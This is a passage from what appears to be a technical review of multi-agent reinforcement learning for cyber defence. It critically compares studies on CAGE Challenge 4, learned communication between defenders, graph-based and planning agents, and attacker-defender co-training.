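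In another of Wiebe's tests, the monitoring action reported only 25% of attacks instead of all of them, and QMIX's score fell by about one point, from −40.6 to −41.7. The defenders could still see the processes on their machines, but Wiebe concluded that they were making little use of their observations.

### Whether a central critic helps

Wang and Dechene (2024) tested whether centralised critics help. They used CAGE Challenge 4, where five defenders share a larger network, but ran only the first phase of the mission and shortened episodes from 500 steps to 50. They compared independent and centralised critics for PPO and for A2C, an older method without PPO's clipping. They ran each of the four variants 25 times, with 1,000 episodes per run.

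The centralised critic helped A2C but made little difference to PPO. Both comparisons are fairly well controlled, because the two variants of each algorithm shared their settings. The comparison between A2C and PPO is less well controlled, because the learning rate, discount factor and update schedule all differed. The runs were also short, at most 50,000 steps compared with a million in Wiebe's experiments. A centralised critic might matter more later in training, when the defenders have learned the basics and have more to gain from coordination.

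Longer episodes did not change the result for PPO. *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, October 2025) compared IPPO, MAPPO, QMIX and MADDPG on CAGE Challenge 4, using full 500-step episodes and five runs per method. MAPPO started better, but IPPO caught up and finished slightly ahead. Both clearly beat QMIX and MADDPG. Rigoni and colleagues suggest that PPO explores better because its policies choose actions at random, and that the other two methods learn partly from outdated experience. However, they tuned the learning rate and discount factor using IPPO, which may have put QMIX and MADDPG at a disadvantage.

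They also tried to solve the credit-assignment problem directly by rewarding each defender for the state of its own zone. This did worse than the shared reward, as did a mixture of the two. They attribute this to defenders with little to guard rarely receiving any feedback. Individual rewards can also create bad incentives, because a defender that loses points only for its own zone has no reason to accept a penalty there to protect a neighbour.

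Rigoni and colleagues then examined the trained defenders' behaviour. The defenders tended to act more forcefully on machines where the attacker had gained access, but they often kept analysing machines that the attacker fully controlled. The researchers found no consistent link between the attacker's activity and the defenders' reactions. This resembles Wiebe's finding about missing alerts, which came from a different simulator task and different algorithms. All the methods scored below the best entries in the public challenge.

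### Whether communication helps

The other Royal Military College thesis, *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, 2024), is the most detailed early test of learned messages. It used a CyMARL network of six machines. One defender guarded the users' subnet and the other guarded an operational subnet with a critical server. The attacker had to take over a particular user machine to discover the operational subnet. In the original script, the attacker could then ignore that machine, so Contractor changed the script to make the attacker keep depending on the machine. After the change, a defender that cleaned the machine in time sent the attacker back to its starting point.

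Contractor compared DIAL with QMIX and with a version of DIAL that had no messages. Each had three training runs, and Contractor tested the resulting policies on 128 episodes per run. The versions of the game became progressively more complex:

| Version of the game | DIAL | DIAL without messages | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of exploits detected | −4.9 ± 1.4 | −5.3 ± 1.4 | −4.2 ± 1.1 |
| 50% of exploits detected | −8.2 ± 1.5 | −9.1 ± 1.7 | −7.3 ± 1.2 |
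| 50% detected; a message unlocks "analyse" | −6.4 ± 0.9 | −9.5 ± 1.5 | −7.1 ± 1.3 |
| As above, with a "block" action | −3.6 ± 0.8 | −16.9 ± 1.9 | −7.8 ± 1.2 |
| With "block" and an ordinary user | −18.4 ± 1.8 | Not run | −32.7 ± 2.3 |
| With "block" and a third subnet | −26.4 ± 1.5 | Not run | −43.4 ± 4.6 |
| With "block", but only 50% of port scans detected | −68.7 ± 22.4 | Not run | −9.6 ± 1.5 |

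In the first two versions, messages made almost no difference. Early in training, the operational defender warned its teammate about port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for services to exploit, but these warnings died out as training continued. Contractor attributes this to the networks' memory, which let the defenders predict, after thousands of episodes, when the scripted attacker would have taken a machine and clean it without an alert. An APT that waits for months doesn't act on such a predictable schedule, so this skill would probably not carry over.

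Contractor then changed the rules to make messages useful. Defenders could remove or restore only after detecting a threat, and DIAL's defenders could analyse a machine only after a detection or a message from a teammate. Under these rules, DIAL learned a simple protocol. When the operational defender saw a port scan, it sent a 1 and, if it had the option, blocked traffic from the users' subnet. The other defender then analysed its machines, found the hidden intruder and restored the affected machine.

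These results show that defenders can learn a useful signal, but they probably overstate its value. The baselines could analyse machines at any time, so DIAL differed from them in its available actions as well as its messages. The score of the team without messages also fell from −9.5 to −16.9 when it gained the "block" action, although it could have kept its old score by never blocking. Some of DIAL's advantage therefore comes from the baseline's failure to train well. Contractor also didn't test a fixed rule that sends a warning after every port scan, which is essentially what DIAL learned.

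The protocol was fragile. When the defenders missed half of the port scans, DIAL scored −68.7 and QMIX −9.6 (last row of the table). Contractor found that cooperation broke down without a reliable sign of attack. A patient intruder would try to avoid giving such a sign, and one with stolen passwords may not need to scan for vulnerable services at all.

*Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025), a later article from the same project, presents DIAL more favourably. It reports the comparisons with QMIX but leaves out the team without messages and the failed port-scan test. It describes DIAL as outperforming agents that need information about the whole network, but QMIX needs it only during training, and its defenders act on local observations afterwards.

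*Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah, March 2026) replaced DIAL with CommFormer, an algorithm that learns which defenders should be able to send messages to which others, up to a fixed number of links. On the six-machine network, CommFormer settled on a good policy nearly four times faster than DIAL. Its average reward during training was −6.54 ± 5.11, against −7.9 ± 14.39 for DIAL, so the main gains were in speed and stability.

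CommFormer's better results may not come from better messages. It also uses a different type of neural network, and it chooses the defenders' actions one after another, with each choice available to the next defender. Choosing actions in this way makes the team behave somewhat like a single controller.

Popa and colleagues then gave the defenders different roles. With a separate firewall agent that could only block traffic, the average reward was −9.18 ± 8.89. They also tried one defender per machine alongside the firewall agent. This required changes to the rewards and training settings, and learning became unstable late in training. In the logs from both set-ups, defenders acted on information that only a teammate could have observed. Popa and colleagues conclude that mixed teams can outperform other algorithms, but they didn't run DIAL, or any other method, on the mixed-role networks.

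Rigoni and colleagues also tested messages, but wrote the protocol themselves. Their defenders sent either their intended action or a summary of malicious activity in their zone. Some of the longer messages helped early in training, but none brought a lasting improvement, and a two-bit warning made results worse. Unlike Contractor, they did not make any action depend on a message. Together, the experiments suggest that communication helps when the game gives defenders a specific need for it, and that neither CyMARL's original rules nor CAGE Challenge 4 clearly creates such a need.

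### The missing comparison with one central agent

A single agent that receives every defender's observations and chooses every action could, in principle, do at least as well as any team, because it could copy the team's policies. The reasons for using a team are therefore practical. A central agent has the problems of scale noted earlier, and its failure would leave the whole network undefended. None of these studies trained a central agent and a team with the same information, which researchers would need to do to find out whether a team is worth having.

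| Study | One central agent | Same team with and without messages | Simple heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiebe | No | No | Yes |
| Contractor | No | Yes, in four of seven versions | No |
| Wang and Dechene | No | No | No |
| Contractor and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Rigoni and colleagues | No | Yes, with hand-written messages | No |
| Popa and colleagues | No | No | No |

Wiebe also let every defender see and act on the whole of the large network. With three defenders, this improved QMIX's score from −40.6 to −31.8. Two defenders scored −29.0, or −28.0 when they had different actions. IQL followed the same pattern. The smaller teams did slightly better with the same information, even though they took fewer actions per step. Wiebe did not run the obvious next test, a single defender.

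Testing a central agent would also have shown how much communication could help. Messages can at best give each defender everything its teammates know, so the performance gap between a team that cannot communicate and a well-trained central agent is roughly the most that communication could add. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether DIAL's one-bit signal provided most of this possible gain or only a little.

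Testing a central agent on the small networks would have taken little compute. Contractor's two defenders had about eight actions each, so a central agent would have chosen among about 64 combinations. Contractor also notes that single agents had already defended similar networks successfully in earlier CAGE Challenges. In CAGE Challenge 4, however, four defenders have more than 80 actions each and the fifth has more than 200, which gives over 8 billion combinations. A central agent there would need a way to avoid comparing them all, such as choosing an action for each zone in turn.

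## Cooperating defenders against a scripted attacker: the CAGE Challenge 4 experiments

Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues organised CAGE Challenge 4 to find out whether teams of defenders can protect a large company network better than a single agent (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, 2025). Entrants competed on a public leaderboard until May 2024, and researchers have kept using the challenge's scoring procedure, which reports the mean score over 100 random episodes of 500 steps each.

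### The network and the mission

In the scenario, one country flies surveillance drones along its border and a rival attacks the base that coordinates them. The computers form four networks joined by the internet:

- Deployed networks A and B each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. Each of these four zones has its own defender.
- The headquarters network has a public access zone, an admin zone and an office network. A fifth defender looks after all three.
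- The contractor network controls the drones and has no defender. The attacker starts there and always keeps a foothold.

The simulator draws a new layout for every episode, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each zone. Each defender receives a fixed-length list of numbers with room for 16 machines per zone and zeros in the unused places. The list gives the mission phase, which links are blocked and which should be, and two alarm flags per machine, one for suspicious processes and one for suspicious connections. It ends with an eight-bit message from each of the other four defenders. The list has 92 numbers for a defender with one zone and 210 for the headquarters defender.

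Every machine has a simulated user, or green agent, who works locally, contacts a service or does nothing. Each piece of work has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, so ten users who worked on every step would cause one every ten steps on average. Users also sometimes open phishing emails, which give the attacker a foothold inside a defended zone without breaking in from outside.

An episode has three phases: preparation (phase 1), a mission in network A (phase 2A), and a mission in network B (phase 2B). The documented penalties vary by phase. Each cell below gives the points lost when a user's local work fails, when a user can't reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a service or a user connects to a compromised one.

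| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

The team loses points in phase 1 for failures in the contractor network, where it has no defender, so a perfect score of zero may be impossible.

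The zeros for the operational zones reflect a firewall policy that changes with the mission. During phase 2A, Operational Zone A should have no connection to any other zone, so its defender can block all traffic without disrupting users or incurring a penalty. This closes the network route into the zone during the phase when an attack there carries a ten-point penalty. But blocking does not remove an intruder who is already inside, and phishing can still let in another. A good team would remove any intruders from the zone before the phase begins.

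### An attacker with fixed probabilities

TTCP scores every entry against the same attacker, a program called FiniteStateRedAgent. At most one copy of it operates in each zone, though a copy can hold several machines. It keeps a list of the machines it knows and records how far it has got with each. When it is free to act, it picks a machine from the list at random and then draws an action from a fixed table. CAGE Challenge's *Red Overview* gives these probabilities:

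| What the attacker has on the machine | Zone not yet scanned | Zone already scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Its address | Scan the zone 50%, fast service scan 25%, quiet service scan 25% | Fast service scan 50%, quiet service scan 50% |
| A list of its services | Scan the zone 25%, check for decoys 25%, exploit a service 50% | Check for decoys 25%, exploit a service 75% |
| User-level access | Scan the zone 50%, escalate to full control 50% | Escalate to full control 100% |
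| Full control | Scan the zone 50%, disrupt a service 25%, degrade the machine 25% | Disrupt a service 50%, degrade the machine 50% |

A fast service scan takes one step and has a 75% chance of raising an alarm, while the quiet version takes three steps and has a 25% chance. When the attacker checks for decoys, it misses a decoy half the time. It can withdraw from a machine to cover its tracks, but that action has a probability of zero in the table.

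The attacker spreads between zones mainly through one server in each zone. When it gains full control of that server, it learns the addresses of the corresponding servers in connected zones.

The script responds to events, such as whether an exploit succeeded or failed. However, it doesn't adapt to a defender that always restores machines after a certain kind of alarm, and it doesn't time its attacks for the phase in which they would do the most damage.

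### One intrusion, step by step

This example uses the published durations and illustrative outcomes for the random draws. It is set in phase 1. The attacker controls the key server in the contractor network and has learned the address of the key server in Restricted Zone A.

1. **Steps 1–3.** The attacker scans the server's services quietly and raises no alarm.
2. **Steps 4–7.** It exploits one of the services and gains user-level access. Monitoring flags a suspicious process.
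3. **Steps 8–9.** The defender of Restricted Zone A analyses the server and finds malware. In the same two steps, the attacker escalates to full control and learns the address of the key server in Operational Zone A.
4. **Steps 10–14.** The defender restores the server. Each user who tries to reach it in the meantime costs the team three points. The attacker runs a fast scan of the next server on step 10 and starts a four-step exploit, which would finish on step 14.

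The restore and the exploit both finish on step 14. If the defender had restored the server immediately after the alarm, the restore would have finished on step 12 and cut the attacker off before the exploit was complete. But a defender that restores after every alarm will often shut down a healthy server, because users also trigger false alarms.

Cooperation could also help here. The defender of Operational Zone A may get its own alarm on step 10. If its teammate had warned it on step 8, it could have placed a decoy or blocked the link before the scan began. Blocking the link in phase 1 incurs a penalty whenever a user needs it, so the warning would have to be reliable.

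The attacker is usually slower than this. Even if it picked this server every time, it would choose the quiet scan, the exploit and the escalation in a row only about 6% of the time. At its fastest, it needs seven steps to go from knowing an address to full control, the same number the defender needs for an analysis followed by a restore.

### KEEP: the network as a graph

A standard neural network is badly suited to layouts that change between episodes. It has separate weights for each position in the observation list, so what it learns about an intrusion on the third machine doesn't carry over to the same intrusion on the seventh. King, Bowman and Huang (2025) report in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* that just reordering the machines can make such agents perform no better than random.

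Their own defender, which later papers call KEEP, represents the network as a graph. Nodes represent machines and other parts of the system, edges represent the relationships between them, and each node has a list of features, such as alarms. A defender's actions edit this graph. For example, blocking traffic deletes an edge, and restoring a machine changes the features of its node.

KEEP chooses an action as follows:

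1. Each node v starts with its features as a vector, h(v).
2. A graph layer replaces this vector with h′(v) = σ(W · m(v) + b). Here m(v) is an average over the vectors of v and its neighbours, W and b are trained weights that every node shares, and σ is a simple nonlinear function.
3. Another layer does the same with the new vectors. Each node's vector now contains information about everything up to two links away.
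4. A small network turns each machine's vector into one score per action, again with the same weights for every machine. For an action on a link, the input is the product of the vectors at its two ends, entry by entry.
5. A softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities, and the defender draws its action from them.

With ten machines and four possible actions on each, step 4 produces 40 scores. An eleventh machine adds four scores but no new weights, so the policy can keep running without retraining. PPO trains the policy and a critic, which each have their own two graph layers.

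One weakness is that a machine's score depends only on what is within two links of it. A small alarm might deserve attention when nothing else is wrong, but not when an intruder controls a server elsewhere in the network. King and colleagues address this in one version of their design by adding a summary of the whole graph to every machine's vector.

KEEP scored −193.68 on the public leaderboard. *ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for two standard methods that use the fixed list of numbers. PPO scored −597.28 and DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, scored −606.20. KEEP also uses PPO, so most of the roughly 400-point difference between the two probably comes from the graph, although they may differ in other ways.

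### A simple rule that beat learned defenders

King and colleagues describe KEEP as the best policy in the challenge that does not rely on hand-written rules. KEEP came fifth on the leaderboard. If both statements are right, the four entries above it all used such rules.

The security company PUNCH Cyber submitted both rule-based and learned defenders. According to its paper, *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions*, its best entry did much better than its learned agents by analysing each machine in turn and restoring it if it was infected. The company had to add the results of each analysis to the observation because the standard observation leaves them out. Part of the rule's advantage may therefore have come from better information.

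The rule is slow, since analysing 16 machines takes 32 steps and the headquarters defender could need 96 steps for its three zones before it restored anything. The rule's success suggests that the scripted attacker often leaves defenders that much time. PUNCH Cyber also ran the same routine in every zone, so defenders can do well in this benchmark without any coordination. This fits the finding by Rigoni and colleagues that hand-written messages brought no lasting improvement there.

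### H-MARL: dividing the work into jobs

Singh and colleagues' H-MARL (2025) combines human knowledge with learning. It divides a defender's task into jobs, such as investigating the network and recovering machines, and trains a separate sub-policy for each job with PPO. A master policy selects which sub-policy acts next. Each sub-policy solves a smaller problem than a KEEP defender does. For example, the recovery sub-policy never has to choose between restoring a machine and deploying a decoy.

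H-MARL has two versions. In H-MARL Expert, the master policy is a hand-written rule, which might call the recovery sub-policy whenever there is evidence of a compromise and the investigation sub-policy otherwise. In H-MARL Meta, the master policy is another neural network that learns from reward.

The expert rule works from the first episode. A learned master has to discover when each job is useful from a reward that also depends on four teammates, but it could find exceptions that the rule's author missed. For example, it might learn to delay a restore in Operational Zone A until the mission there ends, if restoring sooner would reduce the reward more than leaving the intruder in place. It could also learn habits that suit only the scripted attacker, such as checking at particular intervals.

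Rice and colleagues give the published score of H-MARL Expert as −129.53, with a standard deviation of 44.60 over 100 episodes. The standard error of the mean is therefore about 4.5 points, far less than the 64-point gap to KEEP. When Rice and colleagues ran the released versions of both defenders themselves, they got −131.34 for H-MARL Expert and −191.34 for KEEP, close enough to support the published scores. A person decided when H-MARL Expert would do each job, so its better score doesn't show that a team can learn this division of labour by itself.

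Defenders that do nothing score about −6,593. Relative to that baseline, KEEP prevents about 97% of the avoidable loss and H-MARL Expert about 98%. The difference between them is equivalent to six or seven failed tasks in an active mission zone over 500 steps.

Hierarchies also did well in CAGE Challenge 2, an earlier round in which a single defender protected a small network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 16 entries and found hierarchical learners the most capable. A typical design trained one policy against each scripted attacker and used a selector to identify which attacker was present. H-MARL's division by job looks more promising against an APT, because a selector trained on two or three known attackers has no suitable policy for a new one.

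### ACDZero: planning ahead during training

KEEP and H-MARL react to the current situation without explicitly predicting what might follow. ACDZero, by Li and colleagues, adds planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which chess and Go programs use to explore promising sequences of moves. The search normally needs the rules of the game, which a defender doesn't have, so ACDZero learns its own model of the network, an approach taken from the game-playing system MuZero.

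The model has three parts. One turns the defender's history of graph observations into a compact internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. The last one estimates the value of a state and suggests a probability for each action. Before each move in training, ACDZero runs 16 imagined sequences through this model. Within a sequence, it picks the action with the highest value of

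Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the action's average result so far, P is its suggested probability, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it in this state, N(s) is the total for all actions, and c sets the amount of exploration. Suppose the search has tried "analyse" eight times with an average result of 0.5 and "restore" once with a result of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both have a suggested probability of 0.3 and c is 1.25, "analyse" scores 0.63 and "restore" scores 0.96. The search tries "restore" next because one attempt is little evidence of how good it is.

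After the search, ACDZero trains the policy to match how often the search tried each action, which is called distillation. If the search tried "restore" in 12 of the 16 sequences and "analyse" in the other four, training pushes the policy towards choosing them 75% and 25% of the time. ACDZero adds the distillation error and an error for the model's predictions to PPO's usual objective. After training, it drops the search and uses only the policy, which is fast.

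ACDZero scored −150.03. Li and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full ACDZero | −150.03 ± 19.85 |
| Fixed amount of exploration | −158.91 ± 21.33 |
| No random noise at the start of the search | −162.45 ± 20.72 |
| Search but no distillation | −175.23 ± 23.41 |
| No search | −193.68 ± 21.07 |

ACDZero reports a 29.2% improvement over KEEP's score of −193.68, but this figure divides the difference between the two scores by ACDZero's own loss. Relative to KEEP's loss, the reduction is 22.5%.

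The score and spread in the table's last row match, to two decimal places, those that Li and colleagues give for KEEP, and the score is also KEEP's leaderboard result. Two separately trained defenders would almost never match so exactly, so the row probably reuses KEEP's result. If so, ACDZero without its search might score better or worse than −193.68, and the benefit of the search is uncertain. The other rows are more useful for judging the components.

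ACDZero does not have the best score on this benchmark either, since H-MARL Expert's is about 20 points better. Li and colleagues compare ACDZero only with KEEP and the two standard methods. They describe the attackers as adaptive, but they tested against FiniteStateRedAgent, which does not adapt. This matters more for ACDZero than for most defenders because its model learns to predict what happens after each action, and those predictions incorporate the script's behavior. Against an attacker that behaved differently, ACDZero would be using a policy learned partly by planning against the wrong opponent.

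### Smaller choices and cascades

Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, set out to build a defender that people could move to a new network without retraining. Like KEEP, their TERLA agent reads the network as a graph. However, it compresses the graph into 70 numbers and then chooses among only five actions:

- do nothing
- check the machine that looks least compromised
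- remove the intruder from the machine that looks most compromised
- reinstall that machine
- place a decoy on it.

A fixed rule selects the machine each TERLA agent acts on, based on the alarm flags. Five of these agents have 3,125 joint actions, compared with more than eight billion in the full benchmark. They are less precise, however, because an agent can't choose to act on a particular server that matters to the mission. TERLA agents defended about as well as ordinary PPO agents and used their actions more efficiently.

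When a defender in CAGE Challenge 4 requests a new action before its current one has finished, the simulator silently replaces the request with "do nothing". The defender may then learn from the reward for an action it never took. To make training work, Dudman and Bull had to stop sending observations to a defender until its action was complete.

Dudman and Bull also replaced the shared reward with one based on the change in the health of each defender's own zone. Rigoni and colleagues had found that zone rewards made results worse, so the two studies seem to conflict. The difference may arise because TERLA rewards a change in health, which is easier to connect to a recent action than the overall state of the zone. TERLA's small set of actions may also make sparse feedback less of a problem. Neither study tested these explanations. Dudman and Bull don't present TERLA as a cooperative method,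 and its agents neither exchange messages nor block traffic.

HC-MARL, a more recent design, arranges its policies in a hierarchical cascade and reportedly outperforms H-MARL. Rice and colleagues point out that the baseline in that comparison is H-MARL Meta. A better score than H-MARL Meta would show progress among hierarchies that learn their own master policy, but it wouldn't by itself show that HC-MARL is better than H-MARL Expert, whose score most readers will think of as the one to beat.

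### Language models on the team

All the defenders above start with no knowledge of computer security except what their designers build in, whereas a large language model has already been trained on text about malware and incident response. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) is the first study of language models in a multi-agent defence simulator. The researchers connected the models to CAGE Challenge 4 and designed a protocol that lets language-model defenders and learned defenders communicate on the same team.

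They argue that language models avoid costly training and can explain their actions in words, which would help a human analyst decide whether to trust them. An explanation may not give the real reason for an action, but it is still more useful to an analyst than a list of neural-network scores. Castro and colleagues found strengths and weaknesses in both kinds of defender. Their study dates from May 2025, and language models have improved greatly since, so its findings about the models' weaknesses may be out of date.

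Speed is a more lasting problem. The competition allowed three hours for 100 episodes on a small cloud machine, or about a fifth of a second per step for the simulator and all five defenders together. A small policy network can easily meet that limit, but a large language model that reasons about every alarm can't. Masukawa and colleagues cite the computation needed for step-by-step decisions as their reason for having a language model write a complete attack program instead. Real intrusions often leave more time. The attackers at the Polish plant were inside for months, and a slow defender might be good enough in such a case if it made better decisions.

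A hierarchy can reduce how often the language model is consulted. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026), a study of attacking agents, cites *Agentic AI for Cyber Defense* (2025), from the MILCOM military communications conference, in which a language model guides a hierarchical team of learned defenders. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model, with no additional training, to control both a planner and an executor. It tests this design on networks of different sizes in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory with its own rewards, so its results can't be compared with CAGE Challenge 4 scores.

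Other researchers have used language models before the defence begins, to write reward functions for ordinary reinforcement learning in Cyberwheel. The finished defender stays fast because it doesn't run a language model, but a badly written reward could teach it the wrong priorities.

### What a good score supports

Besides the score, Li and colleagues report several measures that show more clearly what a good defence looks like in this benchmark.

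| Measure | PPO with fixed list | KEEP | ACDZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of machines that are clean | 21% | 74% | 82% |
| Share of recovery actions aimed at real intrusions | 14% | 61% | 71% |
| Average steps to recover a machine | 138.6 | 58.7 | 46.2 |
| Successful disruptions per episode | 9.51 | 2.45 | 1.28 |

ACDZero leaves nearly a fifth of the machines compromised and takes 46 steps to recover one, although the attacker can gain full control in seven steps. It still gets a good score because this attacker spends much of its time on machines picked at random and rarely disrupts anything important. An attacker with a definite goal could do far more damage with the same access.

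The scripted attacker is also unusually easy to find because it never goes quiet for long, unlike the intruders at the Polish plant, and it never withdraws.

A score near −130 is good evidence that five defenders, each with a partial view, can contain this attacker on changing network layouts while keeping most users working. That is an achievement in such a large, noisy environment. It isn't strong evidence of teamwork, because PUNCH Cyber's identical, independent routines performed so well. The score also doesn't measure how the defenders would do against an attacker who had studied them first. When Masukawa and colleagues trained an attacker against four CAGE Challenge 4 defenders, the defenders' losses grew by an average of 628%.

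## Experiments in which attacker and defender learn against each other

The CAGE Challenge 4 defenders trained against an attacker whose probabilities never changed. Masukawa and colleagues trained an attacker against frozen defenders and left *co-training*, in which both sides keep learning from each other, for future work. Other researchers have tried co-training, often hoping to produce defenders that can cope with unscripted attacks. Their experiments show that both sides learn, but provide much less evidence that the defenders improve against attackers they did not train against.

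### Training schedules

In *simultaneous self-play*, attacker and defender play a batch of episodes against each other, then both update their policies. The name comes from board games, where a program plays copies of itself. In cyber defence the two sides have different actions, so each needs its own policy. Both start untrained and improve together, so the defender doesn't begin by losing every episode to a well-trained attacker. The drawback is that each side's opponent changes with every update.

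In *alternating training*, one side learns while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. While the defender learns, the attacker is in effect a script, so a rising score means the defender is getting better against that attacker. A long turn gives the defender time to specialise against one opponent. With very short turns, the method is close to simultaneous self-play.

*Coevolution* keeps a whole population of policies on each side. In each generation:

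1. Policies from one population play against policies from the other.
2. Each policy's average result becomes its fitness.
3. The algorithm selects parents, favouring those with higher fitness.
4. It combines and randomly alters the parents to produce the next generation.

This procedure needs no gradients, so the policies can be tables or short programs instead of neural networks. A population can also hold several strategies at once, although a strategy that does badly against the current opponents may die out.

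### Cycling and forgetting

In all three schedules, a policy may improve against its current opponents without improving overall. Suppose an attacker can get in through a stolen password, a phishing email or a server flaw, and the defender can concentrate on logins, email or servers. Each defense stops one route completely and limits the damage from another. The table shows the points the defender loses and the attacker gains.

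| | Stolen password | Phishing | Server flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard logins | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Guard mail | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Guard servers | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the defender starts by guarding logins, and each side in turn learns the best response to the other's latest policy. The attacker learns phishing and gains 2 points. The defender switches to guarding mail and cuts its loss to zero. The attacker then switches to the server flaw, and the defender responds by guarding servers. When the attacker switches to stolen passwords, the defender goes back to guarding logins.

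The final defender is identical to the first, despite three apparent successes in training, where the defender's loss fell from 2 points to 0 in every turn. At equilibrium the defender would guard each area a third of the time and lose 1 point on average, whichever route the attacker chose. Each defender in the cycle loses 2 points to a best-responding attacker, 1 point more than at equilibrium, so its exploitability stays at 1 point throughout.

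Forgetting is a related problem. A real defender can often tell from its alerts which kind of attack is under way, so one neural network could in principle learn a good response to all three routes. But once the attacker stops attacking passwords, training no longer includes those attacks. Later updates can then overwrite the network's response to them, and the training score does not measure this forgetting.

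The usual remedy for cycling is to keep training against old opponents as well as new ones, which double oracle does systematically. A researcher who trains only against the latest opponent can at least check for cycling by testing the final defender against attackers saved earlier in the run. Training a new attacker from scratch against the final defender is a stricter test.

### Simultaneous training with imperfect alerts

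An early multi-agent study from Sydney, *Learning Games for Defending Advanced Persistent Threats in Cyber Systems* (2022), extended APT games to several attackers and several defenders, when most existing models had one of each. It analysed the game's equilibrium and trained the defenders by multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with a new sampling method. The defenders shared their experience, so each could learn from attacks that only another had met. They quickly learned efficient strategies against the attackers in the game, but this result does not show how well they would do against attackers from outside it.

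*Automated Cyber Defense Based on Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (Nguyen, 2025), a master's thesis at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, reports its tests in more detail. The simulated network has five machines in four internal subnets. The attacker starts on the internet and must work inwards. It can scan, use three exploits, raise its privileges in two ways, or wait. The defender can place a decoy, block an internet address, or wait. It can't see which machines the attacker controls and can't clean them, so it has to act on alerts from an intrusion detection system before the attacker gets far.

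Nguyen trained one attacker and one defender simultaneously with PPO in two versions of the game. In the first, every alert is correct, and training ran for 400,000 steps. In the noisy version, ordinary users' remote logins over SSH also set off alerts, and training ran for 3 million steps. Nguyen compared IPPO with MAPPO, whose critics here saw both the attacker's and the defender's information.

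In the noisy version, the attacker first tried exploits against various services, but the defender kept blocking it. The attacker then concentrated on SSH, where the defender couldn't easily distinguish an attack from a false alarm. Nguyen had put the false alarms into the game but had not programmed the attacker to exploit them. Training against a learning attacker can therefore expose weaknesses that someone scripting an attacker might have missed.

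The results for the defenders are less encouraging. The table gives the average number of machines compromised in simulation.

| Defender | Random attacker, correct alerts | Trained attacker, correct alerts | Random attacker, noisy alerts | Trained attacker, noisy alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 1 | 3.80 | 3 |
| MAPPO | 0.64 | 1 | 0.72 | 3 |
| IPPO | 0.64 | 1 | 0.68 | 2 |

Both defenders reduced the number of machines the random attacker took by more than 80%. Nguyen also counts it as a success that trained attackers took only one machine when alerts were correct, but they took only one even with no defender, so the defenders prevented nothing on this measure. With noisy alerts, the MAPPO defender again made no difference, and the IPPO defender reduced the attacker's total by one machine. Nguyen does not report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so this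 one-machine difference is weak evidence that IPPO is more robust.

On the undefended network, the trained attackers did surprisingly badly. With correct alerts they took one machine, while an attacker choosing at random took almost four. They had probably learned habits that worked against a defender who blocks quickly, such as settling for one machine, and kept them when nobody was blocking them. Against the trained defenders they did better than the random attacker, taking 1 machine instead of 0.64. Each side had adapted to the other, and the attacker had become worse at breaking into networks in general.

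Nguyen calls the strongest trained attackers "worst-case". To find them, Nguyen saved both sides' policies every 100,000 steps, played each defender against a pool of saved attackers for 50 episodes each, and recorded the defender's worst result. This is a useful check for forgetting, but a run of 400,000 steps yields only about four saved attackers, none trained against the finished defender. Nguyen also measures exploitability as each defender's distance from the best saved defender instead of from the equilibrium value, so the best one scores zero even if a new attacker could beat it badly.

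The random attacker was the only test opponent that didn't come from co-training, and the defender had already faced similar behavior early in training, because both sides started with random policies. The experiments didn't include a comparison with a defender trained against scripted attackers.

The reward also suits APTs poorly because it almost stops penalizing the defender for long-standing intrusions, although lasting access is what makes an APT dangerous. The defender receives a penalty at every step for each compromised machine, but under the default settings that penalty shrinks by about 10% per step. Ignoring a cap on large penalties, it is below 1% of its initial value after 50 steps of a 150-step episode.

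### Coevolution in CAGE Challenge 4

*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended CAGE Challenge 4 so that the attackers could learn too. Six red agents, the attackers, play against the usual five blue defenders. The red team chooses among the benchmark's attack actions and decides whether to act on the newest, the oldest or a random machine it has discovered. Episodes last 75 steps instead of 500.

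Some of the controllers are tables that give the probability of each action in each situation, like the benchmark's scripted attacker. Others are short Python programs built from "if" statements, such as a rule to restore a machine when it contains suspicious files. In one variant, a language model rewrote these programs to produce new candidates. Because the controllers aren't neural networks, the study is evidence about co-training in general more than about deep reinforcement learning.

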